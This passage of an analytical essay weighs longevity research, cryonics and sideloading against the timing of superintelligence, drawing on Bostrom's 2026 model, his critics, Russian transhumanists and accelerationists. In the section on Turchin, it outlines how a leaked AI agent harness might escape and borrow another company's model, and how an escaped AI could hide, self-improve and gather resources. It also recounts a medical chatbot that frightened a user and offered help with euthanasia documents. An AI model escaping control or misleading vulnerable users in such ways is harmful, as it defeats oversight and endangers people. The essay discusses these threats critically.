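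Others without his financial interest have had the same idea. The LessWrong post *Focusing on longevity research as a way to avoid the AI* blames the AI race on a "nothing to lose" mindset among people who expect to die anyway. If aging were already curable, they would be risking an indefinitely long life. In *Alex P's Shortform*, Alex P reports from experience that people in longevity circles are very excited about AI curing aging and dismiss worries about safety. Alex P expects real progress on aging to make them less resistant to slowing AI down. Zeleznikow-Johnston makes a similar case for brain preservation. He argues that if dying people had a plausible way to reach future medicine, society would feel less pressure to rush towards AI for immediate cures.

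All of them assume that the fear of death is an important reason for haste. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that there is no evidence of this, and its author conceded the point, explaining that people rarely admit to wanting to live forever. Alex P's observation is about longevity enthusiasts, who do not run the leading AI companies. Wood himself lists profit, geopolitics and personal prestige among the other causes of recklessness. A cure for aging would not remove any of these, since companies and governments would still fear their rivals.

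One of the LessWrong author's examples counts against the theory. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the media that he had no interest in living forever, but he signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains for uploading. The author takes this as proof that Altman secretly wants immortality. If so, it also shows that someone can have a backup plan and still build AI as fast as before. But Altman may think his chances with Nectome are poor, and one case is weak evidence either way. Surveys could ask AI developers whether they would accept a longer delay if they expected to live to 150, and would cost less than any mouse experiment.

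The available methods may also be too weak to change anyone's mind. Three extra years from metformin would hardly reassure a man of seventy who thinks superintelligence is twenty years away. Cryonics would offer far more time if it worked, but in about fifty years it had attracted only those 250 people. Most people find the idea strange, doubt that revival will work, or do not want to wake up among strangers. With so few takers, cryonics cannot do much to relieve pressure on a whole society, although it could influence AI policy if those few included people who shape it.

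Success against aging could even speed up AI development. Engineers who now retire or decline mentally at seventy could keep building more powerful systems for decades, and more people currently work on making AI powerful than on making it safe. If AI helped find the treatments, the public might want more of it. But safety researchers would keep their experience too, and politicians who expected to live for centuries would have more to fear from a disaster.

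Wood's proposal has one clear advantage over a simple bet on faster AI, because longevity research may keep people healthy even if it has no effect on how they develop AI. For that reason, he presents it as an addition to alignment research, regulation and selective pauses. Its claimed benefit for AI safety is speculative, though, and it would have to compete with more direct uses of money given mainly for safety.

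### Whether there is time for any of this

Batin and colleagues wrote in 2017 that if AGI came early, it would make geroprotectors obsolete. A year later, Turchin and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming in their calculations about medicine that AI would arrive in 2100. They recommended an earlier date for calculations about risk. Using different dates is prudent when the calculations are separate, since it avoids counting on AI for rescue or ignoring its danger. But someone choosing between funding metformin and slowing AI down has to use the same date for both.

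The foundation's members relied on a survey that put the chance of AGI by 2062 at 50 percent. Some prominent forecasts now put AGI much earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50 percent.

If AGI arrives that soon, geroprotectors will come too late. A six-year metformin trial that started in January 2027 would end in 2033. Wood is trying to change people's expectations, so he needs only a striking result in mice, but if the mice are to live another 24 months on average, researchers have to watch them for more than two years. A full experiment that began at the end of 2026 could not finish before 2029.

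However, early AGI would not immediately make the drugs useless. *A mini-rant about AI and longevity* argues that even a superintelligence could not rush human trials. If that is right, people will have to survive for some time after AGI arrives, and a drug that adds a year or two could keep some of them alive until the trials are finished. Geroprotectors would be even more useful if governments slowed AI down, since the wait would be longer.

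People can use cryonics and digital records without waiting for clinical trials. An eighty-year-old who takes the forecasts seriously can sign a cryonics contract or start his memoirs this month, but he cannot yet buy a drug that has been shown to slow human aging.

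## How long a person who wants to live should wait for AI

An immortalist who is waiting for superintelligence may die of old age before it arrives, or die along with everyone else because it is unsafe. A longer wait makes an ordinary death more likely, but it also makes a catastrophe less likely if people use the time to make AI safer. A short calculation can find the arrival date that gives a particular person the best chance of surviving. This analysis is not the foundation's. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by Bostrom (2026), contains a much fuller version.

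### The waiting rule

Suppose a woman has a constant hazard m, and a superintelligence that arrives t years from now has a probability p(t) of killing everyone. She benefits only if she is still alive when it arrives and it turns out to be safe. The chance of both is

S(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t))

Her chance of living until then, e^(−mt), shrinks by a proportion m each year. The chance of a safe outcome, 1 − p(t), grows as AI becomes safer. Their product rises as long as the growth is faster than the shrinkage, which is the case when

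−p′(t) / (1 − p(t)) > m

Here p′(t) is the yearly change in the risk, which is negative while the risk is falling. So she should keep waiting as long as the chance of a safe outcome grows at a yearly percentage rate higher than her own hazard.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent today and falls by a little under a tenth of its value each year, so that p(t) = 0.2 × e^(−0.1t). In the first year the chance of a safe outcome rises from 80 to 81.9 percent, a relative gain of about 2.4 percent. Anyone whose hazard of death, m, is lower than that should wait. As the risk falls, each further year brings a smaller gain, and they should stop waiting when the risk reaches m / (m + 0.1). The table shows three people's chances of reaching a safe superintelligence.

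| Hazard | Arrives now | After 8 years | After 30 years | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 90% | 96% | about 30 years |
| 1% | 80% | 84% | 73% | about 8 years |
| 3% | 80% | 72% | 40% | none |

In rich countries, people in their thirties, sixties and seventies face roughly these hazards. The 20 percent risk and the speed at which it falls are illustrative, since nobody has measured either.

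The table also assumes that people don't age while they wait. If the hazard doubles every seven years, the figure given in the foundation's 2017 article, someone who starts at 0.1 percent should wait about 15 years instead of 30, and someone who starts at 1 percent should wait about four years instead of eight.

The answer changes if waiting does not reduce p. The best wait is then zero for every mortal person, however large the risk. With the risk fixed at 20 percent, waiting thirty years lowers the chance of success from 80 to 78 percent for the person with the lowest hazard, and to 33 percent for the person with the highest. Even if the risk is 99 percent, waiting a year only makes the 1 percent chance of success slightly smaller.

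That last result shows a weakness in the rule, which gives no value to ordinary life. A healthy woman of thirty would be foolish to give up fifty good years for a 1 percent chance of a thousand. Bostrom's model corrects this by also counting the years people live before superintelligence arrives.

### Whether future people count

Bostrom's earlier answer was very different. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with the energy that stars pour into empty space, which an advanced civilisation could use to support an enormous number of people. Although each second of delay loses trillions of possible lives, Bostrom argued that preventing extinction matters far more than speed. The stars will last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for decades, so it would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. He calculated that lowering existential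 risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The waiting rule gives a similar result for a civilisation as for a patient, so even someone who cares only about the far future would not want to wait forever. If humanity's future would last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it, so m is one in a billion. With the same falling risk as before, the best wait is about 170 years. Other dangers to humanity in the meantime would shorten it. At the 0.3 percent yearly risk from nuclear war and similar threats assumed in an earlier example, the best wait drops to 19 years.

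All of this depends on counting people who do not exist yet. The person-affecting view counts only benefits and harms to people who exist or will exist anyway, so it is no loss if trillions of possible people are never born. Extinction would still be terrible because it would kill eight billion people, but nearly all of them will die within a century if nothing changes. On this view, the risk that matters is their own risk of death, which is far higher than one in a billion.

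The person-affecting view faces the non-identity problem. If parents can have either a child whose life will be barely good or a different child whose life will be wonderful, choosing the first harms nobody, because that child would not otherwise have existed. The view therefore seems to permit a choice that most people find hard to accept. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* says this has long been considered the most serious objection to the view, but that a growing number of philosophers accept that the choice is permissible, and others have constructed versions of the view that avoid this conclusion.

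An immortalist can skip this debate if he only wants to know what is best for himself, but a government that sets the pace of AI for everyone has to address it.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes the person-affecting view and asks which arrival date for superintelligence would be best for people now alive. He compares developing AI to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than Russian roulette, the one critics often use. The patient may die during surgery but will certainly die without it, and a successful operation would give him many healthy years. It may make sense to wait for a better surgeon, though not for too long. About 170,000 people die every day, Bostrom writes, and if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will die too.

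He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which he models as a constant risk of death of 1/40, or 2.5 percent, a year. In his model, a failed superintelligence kills everyone at once, while a successful one lowers the yearly risk to about 0.07 percent, that of a healthy person in their early twenties, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

If the only choice is between launching superintelligence today and never launching it, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the risk of extinction. That is true for any risk below about 97 percent. This limit depends heavily on how much AI can extend life. If it added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

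Few people face that choice, since they can also launch later. For this case Bostrom derives the best waiting time as

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the hazards before and after a successful launch. When the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. If life after superintelligence becomes so valuable that ordinary years hardly matter, his result turns into the waiting rule above.

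He also calculates waiting times for people who discount the future by 3 percent a year, meaning they care a little less about each later year.

| Risk today | Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Best wait with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years |
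| 95% | no fall | none | never launch |

Discounting future years lengthens the wait, because most of the gain from superintelligence lies centuries away, while the people it might kill would lose years in the near future. The wait is short when progress on safety is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often also when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

Bostrom then makes the people in his model more cautious. Few people would toss a coin to double their remaining years or die on the spot, so he values each extra year less the more years a person already has. He also assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now, and keeps the 3 percent discount rate. If the risk that everyone dies starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8.4 years. Even these fairly cautious people would then accept a 20.6 percent risk at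 launch.

The figure of 1,400 years has little effect on timing. Replacing it with 11,900 years, the life expectancy that follows from the foundation's figures, shortens the eight-month wait in the table to five months.

The 2.5 percent hazard matters much more, and it is too high for this purpose. If 170,000 people die every day, 62 million die each year, or just under 0.8 percent of the eight billion alive. The model has more than three times as many people dying in the first year of a delay because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. With a hazard of 0.78 percent, the same formula turns the eight-month wait into about eleven years, or slightly less because people would grow older while they waited. Bostrom rightly asks readers not to fixate on his specific numbers.

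### Getting to AGI quickly and then pausing

The more elaborate version of the model separates the years before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. Bostrom expects researchers to learn much more about safety once they can study the actual system. In his scenarios, the risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year before AGI. Once AGI is built, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent for another year, and more slowly after that.

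On these assumptions, the first 1.3 years of a pause cut the risk by 48 percent. Ten years of research before AGI, cutting the risk by 5 percent a year, would reduce it by only 40 percent. If AGI would normally be ten years away and the risk today is 20 percent, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

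The case for hurrying to AGI depends on that burst of progress. It is plausible, because engineers usually learn more from a real machine than from a sketch of one, but Bostrom chose the rates himself. The model also puts the whole risk of an AI catastrophe at the moment of launch, so it leaves out an AGI that escapes or is stolen during the pause. He partly allows for such dangers in a variant where ordinary mortality doubles once AGI exists. The best pause then shrinks, for example from 1.3 years to less than seven months if AGI is available today and the risk is 20 percent.

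Lower mortality can lengthen the best pause, which matters most to people who work on aging. Bostrom supposes that mortality drops to 0.07 percent a year once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it. If AGI is available today, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 when the risk from AI is 50 percent, and from 6.3 years to 18 when it is 80 percent. At 20 percent it stays at 1.3 years, because most of the easy safety gains have been made by then and the 3 percent discount rate still makes people impatient. Halving the discount rate as well raises the pause at 50 percent risk to almost 15 years.

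People could accept a long delay of AGI even before treatments for aging arrive. Bostrom imagines that everyone becomes confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. They could then postpone AGI for fifty years at a modest risk of death. They would face the normal risk for the first five years and a tenth of it for the other 45, which adds up to the risk of nine and a half years at today's mortality.

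He does not treat his results as policy advice, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. It might drive development into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI might leap forward dangerously once the pause ended. He most favours a pause in which the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he thinks the current lead is a few months at most, so a pause of 1.3 years would probably need an agreement between rivals, which is harder to get.

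### What the calculation leaves out

The paper upset people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk, including Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his own views about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to the decision to analyse only the interests of living people and leave future generations for later work. In his view, this lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere calculations, even though he is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. Häggström also doubts that the model describes what living people want. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

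Häggström also objects that nobody has asked the world's population about superintelligence, whereas a heart patient decides whether to have the operation. He would require the informed consent of a solid majority before anyone builds superintelligence.

Bostrom has answered similar criticisms from others in the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit wrote that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years misses both wishes. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but replied that concern for their children favours a later date while concern for their parents favours an earlier one. He said that the wish for the world to survive belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside. On the question of who decides, he said that working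 out the tradeoffs can inform a patient's choice without making it for him.

The reply about parents is reasonable, but it does not address the wish for the world to survive. Someone without children may still care a great deal whether people exist in the year 3000, and no opposing consideration offsets that concern.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was harsher, comparing the person-affecting view to the attitude of someone who would kill anybody to stay alive. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on a very small chance of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. Bostrom had already told Kulveit that he would not argue that the view is correct, but that it was worth examining separately because it may be part of a more plausible and complex view. He answered Habryka that governments behave more as if they want to benefit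 their present citizens than as if they value all possible future people equally. Habryka accepted this but thought it beside the point, because politicians may care less about future people but would still call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile and then lived out their lives happily.

Habryka's example is persuasive because there would be no loss in the model in that case. But it doesn't show that living people's interests should count for nothing. Most people probably care about both living people and future generations, and another commenter calculated how a mild concern for the future would change the wait. In Bostrom's case with a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, waiting eight months gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait eleven years. The risk of extinction would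 then be about 6 percent, compared with about 19 percent after eight months. Nearly a quarter of the people now alive would die during the longer wait in the model, which is a heavy loss. But people now alive would still have an average life expectancy of a thousand years, and humanity would be much more likely to survive.

The same commenter pointed to a footnote where Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. The simplest version of the model then treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97 percent of people. Almost nobody would agree to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet that outcome seems better than a 97 percent chance of extinction, because the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy goes up, not that such a risk is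 acceptable. He also saw moral reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from letting technology progress.

Several readers asked about anti-aging research that does not need superintelligence. One, quetzal_rainbow, thought that cryonics offered much the same hope without the danger of killing everyone. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or, better still, in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the optimal wait for superintelligence. He thought present methods of freezing people had a decent chance of already being good enough. But so few people sign up that cryonics does little for the population as a whole, and progress in longevity medicine has been slow. He suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, and he took this as another reason to place any pause as late as possible.

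He did not estimate how likely such progress is, though, and his main results assume that mortality stays at its current level until superintelligence arrives. This matters because a good chance of effective treatments within twenty years would give people in their thirties and forties much less reason to accept a large risk now.

### Old and young want different dates

No single date suits everyone, as the earlier example of the eighty-year-old man and the thirty-year-old woman showed. In the table of hazards, an eight-year delay looks like a compromise between the oldest person and the youngest, but the older one still loses eight percentage points, while the younger one gains ten.

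Bostrom adds that illness, poverty and unhappiness have the same effect as old age, since people whose lives are going badly have less to lose and more to gain. Many philosophers would give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. He argues that most ways of doing this bring the best date for society as a whole closer.

Bostrom rejects a version of the objection that people of eighty have already had a full life, so the young should come first. In this version, years beyond about seventy add little value, which he concedes would make the optimal wait much longer. He thinks people undervalue old age because it now brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence could remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty or more, in which over two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. If they value their time that highly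 even when ill, it is hard to argue that they have had enough of it.

His argument is convincing about what the old stand to gain, but it does not settle how much risk they may impose on others. If a 75-year-old woman with no family launches an unsafe AI, she risks perhaps twelve years of her own life and seventy or more years of a child's life.

In practice, the timing may depend on who holds power. *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a LessWrong commentary from February 2026, points out that Western politics is something of a gerontocracy, so its leaders would have an extra incentive to rush superintelligence. Bostrom also worries that if the people in charge were always healthy and not very old, each group might prefer to wait a few more decades and then hand over to successors who felt the same, and superintelligence would never come.

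### How the foundation's arguments fare

Batin and Turchin argued for speed more than a decade before Bostrom's paper. They claimed that delay does not reduce the risk, which in the waiting rule means that p is constant. If they were right, nobody should wait, whatever their age. But even slow progress on safety would change that conclusion. If research lowered a 20 percent risk by a hundredth of its value each year, people whose yearly chance of dying is below about 0.25 percent would gain from some delay. In rich countries, that includes most people under about forty-five. If research lowered the risk by a tenth of its value each year, nearly everyone under seventy would gain from some delay. Neither the foundation's members nor Bostrom had measurements of how much a year of research reduces the risk.

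The foundation's 2017 article wrongly credited the figure of 100,000 deaths a day to *Astronomical Waste*. The figure would fit better in the 2026 paper, which argues, as the article needed to, that each day of delay means more deaths among people who already exist. But the paper does not support moving fast at every stage. With AGI available and a risk of 20 percent, its reasoning would lead an immortalist to delay deployment for more than a year, while about 170,000 people a day continued to die.

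This analysis supports the foundation's medical work more than its arguments for haste. Halving a hazard from 1 to 0.5 percent lengthens the best wait in the worked example from about 8 years to 14. This links the foundation's two concerns more strongly than Turchin's remark that they do not contradict each other.

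## Russian immortalists compared with accelerationists who want to defeat death

Batin and Turchin argued that more people will die if AI is developed slowly. Many accelerationists, who want AI developed faster and oppose deliberate delay, also give the end of disease or death as a reason. But few of them have written as much as Turchin about how the same AI could kill everyone.

### The Russians since 2022

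Turchin still treats AI as a danger. He posts short notes on LessWrong as "avturchin", and one in *avturchin's Shortform* must date from 2026, because it mentions the AI models GPT-6 and Fable. In it he asks whether an incident at OpenAI is really over. He writes that a runaway AI could not take a model as large as GPT-6 with it, but the "harness", the much smaller program that runs the model as an agent, could escape and use another company's model over the internet as its brain. He recommends assuming that any AI that has leaked onto the internet is still there until somebody proves it is gone, and he calls such proof almost impossible.

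That may be a sensible rule for security staff, but a presumption that nobody can disprove is poor evidence that a rogue AI exists. The harness would also need an account with the other company, which could find the account and cut it off. In a related note, Turchin describes the OpenAI system as a swarm of agents that improved itself and hacked more efficiently than any earlier model. He concludes that it was more intelligent than any previous AI, but skill at hacking does not show that.

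Turchin is calmer in some of his undated notes. An escaped AI has to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and he thinks these tasks interfere with each other, which should slow it down unless it finds a partner, such as a billionaire who also wants power. He also doubts that AI is the "Great Filter", a hypothetical obstacle that stops nearly all life from spreading through space and so explains why we see no aliens. An AI that destroyed its makers could still spread through space, so he thinks the obstacle probably lies in humanity's past. This argument should not reassure an immortalist, because it still allows for an AI that kills everyone and then settles the galaxy.

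Turchin thinks there is a high chance that superintelligence will come soon and be misaligned, which is partly why he has defended the idea of sending messages to the Andromeda galaxy. He hopes the messages would influence the AI, since Andromeda is 2.5 million light years away and nobody there could help in time. At an early stage, the AI could not be sure that no powerful aliens were listening. He compares sending the messages to shouting out of an open window that a man in the room is about to kill you, without knowing whether there are police outside.

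In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Turchin neither supports nor opposes such a pause in the notes described here. His fears seem to be a reason to support one, though someone can expect a misaligned superintelligence and still think a pause would fail.

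Turchin has also warned about AI as a doctor, although he once helped argue that medical AI would be safer than other kinds. An AI persuaded a thirty-year-old friend of his that she was having a heart attack, and she spent a night in hospital, where doctors found nothing. Later it persuaded her that she had untreatable depression. She realised something was wrong when it offered to help prepare documents for euthanasia. AI also gave Turchin exotic explanations for minor symptoms that later went away. He fears such systems could take over anxious people's lives by telling them to get test after test.

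Much of his recent work is on "sideloading", giving a language model a very long description of a person so that it can imitate them. For his own sideload, he wrote about 500 rules describing his personality and added diaries, poetry and other texts. After about a month's work, he judged that one answer in five was exactly what he would have said. His website *OpenSideloading*, last updated in November 2025, presents sideloading as the only "immortality technology" that works today, but gives it a low score as a way for the same person to survive. Sideloading improves on his old plan for digital immortality, but a future AI would still have to complete the process.

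Batin seems to have moved away from the subject of AI. In *Building Support for the War Against Aging*, an interview apparently from 2021, he named nine research priorities, from chronic inflammation to sleep, and AI was not among them. After his move to Los Angeles, he talked in *Mikhail Batin's Crusade Against Aging* about money, politics and hatred of death. He thought the field needed ten or a hundred times more funding, and his own experiments on flies in Istanbul had stopped for lack of money. He came closest to discussing AI when he described his dream of a "self-learning social network" that would keep getting better at convincing people to fight aging. No statement by him since 2022 on AI timelines or an AI pause has been found.

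One of Batin and Turchin's co-authors on the 2017 article now appears to help develop advanced AI. In December 2025, the magazine *Nauka i innovatsii* introduced Sergey Markov, the creator of a chess program, as director of AI development at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, where he leads research on models such as GigaChat. Batin and colleagues listed a Sergey Markov at 19 Vavilov Street in Moscow, the address of Sberbank's headquarters, so he is very probably their co-author. His job does not show what he thinks about the risks of AI.

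Igor Kiriluk, who founded the Russian Transhumanist Movement with Medvedev, Pride and one other activist, died in 2022 at about 48. He had organised Moscow's first meeting on effective altruism. Turchin reported that friends were arranging to have Kiriluk frozen, and a digital recreation of him now exists. None of this shows how fast Medvedev thinks AI should be developed, so the comparison with accelerationists has to rely mainly on Turchin and on what he and Batin wrote together.

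### Faster AI as a cure for death

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted for decades that AI will let people overcome death. The Rolling Stone article *How A.I. Could Reincarnate Your Dead Grandparents — or Wipe Out Your Kids* (Kushner, 2023) contrasted his hopes with the views of Yudkowsky, who expects AI to destroy humanity within decades. Kurzweil also wants to bring back his father. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he keeps fifty boxes of his father's letters, music, bills and other papers to feed into a computer. He expects an AI to send tiny robots to collect DNA from his father's grave and memories from his own brain.

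Fedorov had a very similar plan, which also used the bones of the dead, but he considered resurrection a duty for all of humanity to carry out together, whereas Kurzweil has a private archive and expects a machine to do the work. *OpenSideloading* lists a first attempt, a 2016 chatbot of Fred Kurzweil, which no longer runs because it depended on Google technology that was later discontinued.

Kurzweil pays less attention to danger than *Futurology* does. In *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, Sarosiek (2025) criticises Kurzweil's latest book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, as too idealistic and says it neglects the ethical, social and existential dilemmas of the changes he promises.

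In 2023 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and that deaths which AI could have prevented were a form of murder. The Russians thought that waiting was a mistake, but Andreessen went further and blamed the people who want to wait.

A reader who favours acceleration defended a milder version in the online discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper. The reader compared a government that forcibly stops companies from speeding up medicine to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies. A critic replied that a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure has not harmed the patients who needed it, whereas a factory that gives people cancer has harmed them. The critic later accepted that regulation could lead to deaths but denied that regulators would be responsible for them.

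The surgeon is a poor comparison because surgery endangers only the patient. If the operation might also kill everyone else in the hospital, stopping the surgeon could be right even though the patient would die. The defender of acceleration largely accepted this kind of objection and admitted that the case for speed depended in large part on the risk being low.

Some people who hope for a cure from AI want something more limited than superintelligence. A drug developer quoted in *Only an AI breakthrough can help humans live longer, argues drug developer* (Hetzner, 2024) said the field needed "a ChatGPT moment in longevity". A breakthrough in drug-discovery software would satisfy this wish, and someone who worries about superintelligence could support it too.

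Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, hopes for much more. In a 2024 essay, also called *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI could fit a century of scientific progress into a decade and that this might double the human lifespan. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a data center" that might exist by late 2026 or a few years later. His follow-up, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is about the dangers, including AI that turns against people, misuse, concentrated power and lost jobs. Häggström calls Amodei's position accelerationist, like Bostrom's, because Amodei lists all these dangers and still insists that pushing AI forward is the only option.

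Amodei is closer to Batin and Turchin than Andreessen is, because he expects enormous benefits from AI, writes at length about catastrophe and still wants to keep developing AI. But he runs a company that builds it, while the two Russians had almost no influence on how fast it developed. A mistake about the risk would therefore matter far more if he made it than if they did.

Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, comes closest to the reasoning in *Futurology*. In *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira*, he said that a beneficial superintelligence may be the only way to stop humanity from destroying itself through stupidity, bad emotions and bad social organisation. He also said that if people build it soon, they can cure aging and death and end scarcity. Like Batin and Turchin, he thinks humanity is already in danger and that a good superintelligence would end that danger. His argument supports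 building a beneficial superintelligence soon, but not hurrying if haste makes a harmful one more likely.

Other accelerationists attack the case for caution. In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, answered critics who say that the work of their AI company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. They complained that there is no standard argument to rebut and no single text that unites the critics. The charge of unfalsifiability fits Turchin's advice about leaked AI fairly well. But a danger can be real even when people who fear it disagree about how it would happen, and nobody can safely test a prediction of human extinction by waiting to see whether it comes true.

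Matthew Barnett, one of the three, had earlier challenged the weight people give to future generations. His comments appear under the LessWrong post *Saying the quiet part out loud*, which seems to date from late 2023. Advocates of caution often say that extinction would prevent more than 10^50 future lives. Barnett replied that values always change, so even if the first superintelligence shares ours, something with different values will eventually settle the stars. In his view, solving alignment would therefore only postpone the loss. He concluded that delaying AI to solve alignment is not obviously right, since billions of living people could die in the meantime.

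Another commenter compared this to a ten-year-old who sees a car coming and reasons that she will be a different person in twenty years anyway. Barnett said the comparison would be fairer if she were ninety. A critic objected that gradual cultural change is nothing like being wiped out by an AI developed to maximise share prices. Even if Barnett is right about the distant future, his argument does not make extinction less bad for the eight billion people now alive. It helps the case for faster AI development only if the risk to them is small.

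### Zoltan Istvan's change of mind

Zoltan Istvan, an American transhumanist and former presidential candidate, wants to live indefinitely but has become more worried about AI. When he joined the movement, he thought extreme life extension was about twenty years away. ForkLog's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that by July 2024 he expected AGI to arrive long before the necessary biotechnology, and called AI perhaps "our main threat to achieving immortality". He said AI and the life sciences had advanced at the same pace for a while, but AI had pulled far ahead in the two years before the interview.

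An accelerationist could draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If biotechnology is slow and AI is fast, AI looks like the best hope of a cure. Istvan doubts that a powerful AI would want to help, and imagines it asking why it should make artificial organs for people who are destroying the planet.

This is a weaker reason for caution than it may seem, because an AI that simply refuses to make organs leaves people no worse off than they were without it, and they can go on looking for a cure themselves. Istvan also mentioned a scenario like *The Terminator*, in which AI turns on humanity, and that would be a reason to wait. In those remarks, he did not say this was certain or call for a pause, and he remains optimistic that technology can greatly lengthen life. His example shows that someone can want to defeat death, expect AGI soon and be alarmed about it for that very reason.

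### Delay, extinction and the dead

| | Batin and Turchin | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|
| Whose deaths count? | The living, humanity as a whole and, for Turchin, the dead | Mainly the living |
| How likely is an AI catastrophe? | Likely enough to be one of two main outcomes | Often unlikely or unproven, though Amodei takes it seriously |
| Does speed bring safety? | Yes in *Futurology*, but Turchin later called the pursuit of superhuman AI dangerous | Goertzel thinks a good superintelligence would |
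| Are backups part of the plan? | Yes, cryonics and digital records | Kurzweil keeps records of his father, but the case for speed needs no backups |
| What should be done? | Fund research on aging and prevent catastrophes | Develop AI without deliberate delay |

*Futurology* argues against delaying superintelligence, as the accelerationists do. Batin and Turchin thought that waiting would prolong humanity's vulnerability without making superintelligence safer. Andreessen didn't need to claim that much, because he could accept that a pause would make AI somewhat safer and still argue that it would cause too many deaths.

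The earlier comparison of deaths from aging with the risk of extinction also applies to the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter. Even if the pause had delayed a cure for aging by six months, it would have saved more living people than would have died because of the delay, as long as it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.23 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would have lowered the risk that much.

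Critics of acceleration sometimes overstate their case as well. One describes people who would slow AI only if each year of delay cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point, and warns that following this rule consistently would probably lead to extinction within a century. A 1 percent risk taken every year does add up to about 63 percent over a hundred years, but humanity would move to superintelligence only once. The warning applies better to companies that release one dangerous system after another.

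Turchin's concern for the dead separates him from most accelerationists. He thinks of death as a loss of information, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, so he hopes that a future AI can restore people from frozen brains or good records. He therefore has less reason to rush AI than someone who thinks death is final, although he doesn't draw this conclusion himself.

Sideloads are at least quick to make, and a person who has one can keep improving it while waiting for a better AI. But they are also easy to lose. *OpenSideloading* lists 25 projects, of which six are open source, and all six survive at least as data. The other 19 are closed source, and only a handful of those are still available to the public. A chatbot of Roman Mazurenko, a Muscovite who died at 32, went offline after eight years when the company behind it turned to AI girlfriends. Turchin recommends that others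 protect their sideloads by releasing the data, but he has not released the data for the sideload of Batin that he made in 2024.

*Sideloading*, a longer post on the method, warns that people who refuse consent to uploading will be resurrected only by hostile superintelligences, which do not care about consent. The warning is meant to encourage people to take part, but detailed records might also help a hostile AI. A reader who had thought about preventing sideloads of themselves added that suffering in such a copy would be just as bad if the copy were somebody else.

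Commenters under *Saying the quiet part out loud* disagreed about whether cryonics can replace fast AI. One argued that someone who gives cryonics a 10 percent chance of working and AI a 20 percent chance should prefer AI, even if it has an 80 percent chance of destroying the world. Someone replied that cryonics should be compared with how much rushing AI improves the odds, since AI might arrive in time anyway. If rushing raises the chance of living to see a friendly AI only from 15 to 20 percent, it adds five percentage points, less than the 10 percent chance from cryonics.

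The two groups could agree on an AI pause that exempts medical research. Immortalists would keep much of the help they want from narrow AI, and fewer patients would die because of the delay than under a full pause. But general-purpose models now do much of this research, so a company could train a powerful general model and call it medical. Exempting only specialised tools, such as programs that design drug molecules, would be easier to enforce but would help medicine less.

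A long pause would also make the foundation's original work more important. Leaving research on aging to an aligned AI may be faster if one is expected within a few years, but human biologists will have to do much of the work if alignment takes thirty. Batin's campaign for public money therefore makes at least as much sense if AI development is slow as if it is fast.

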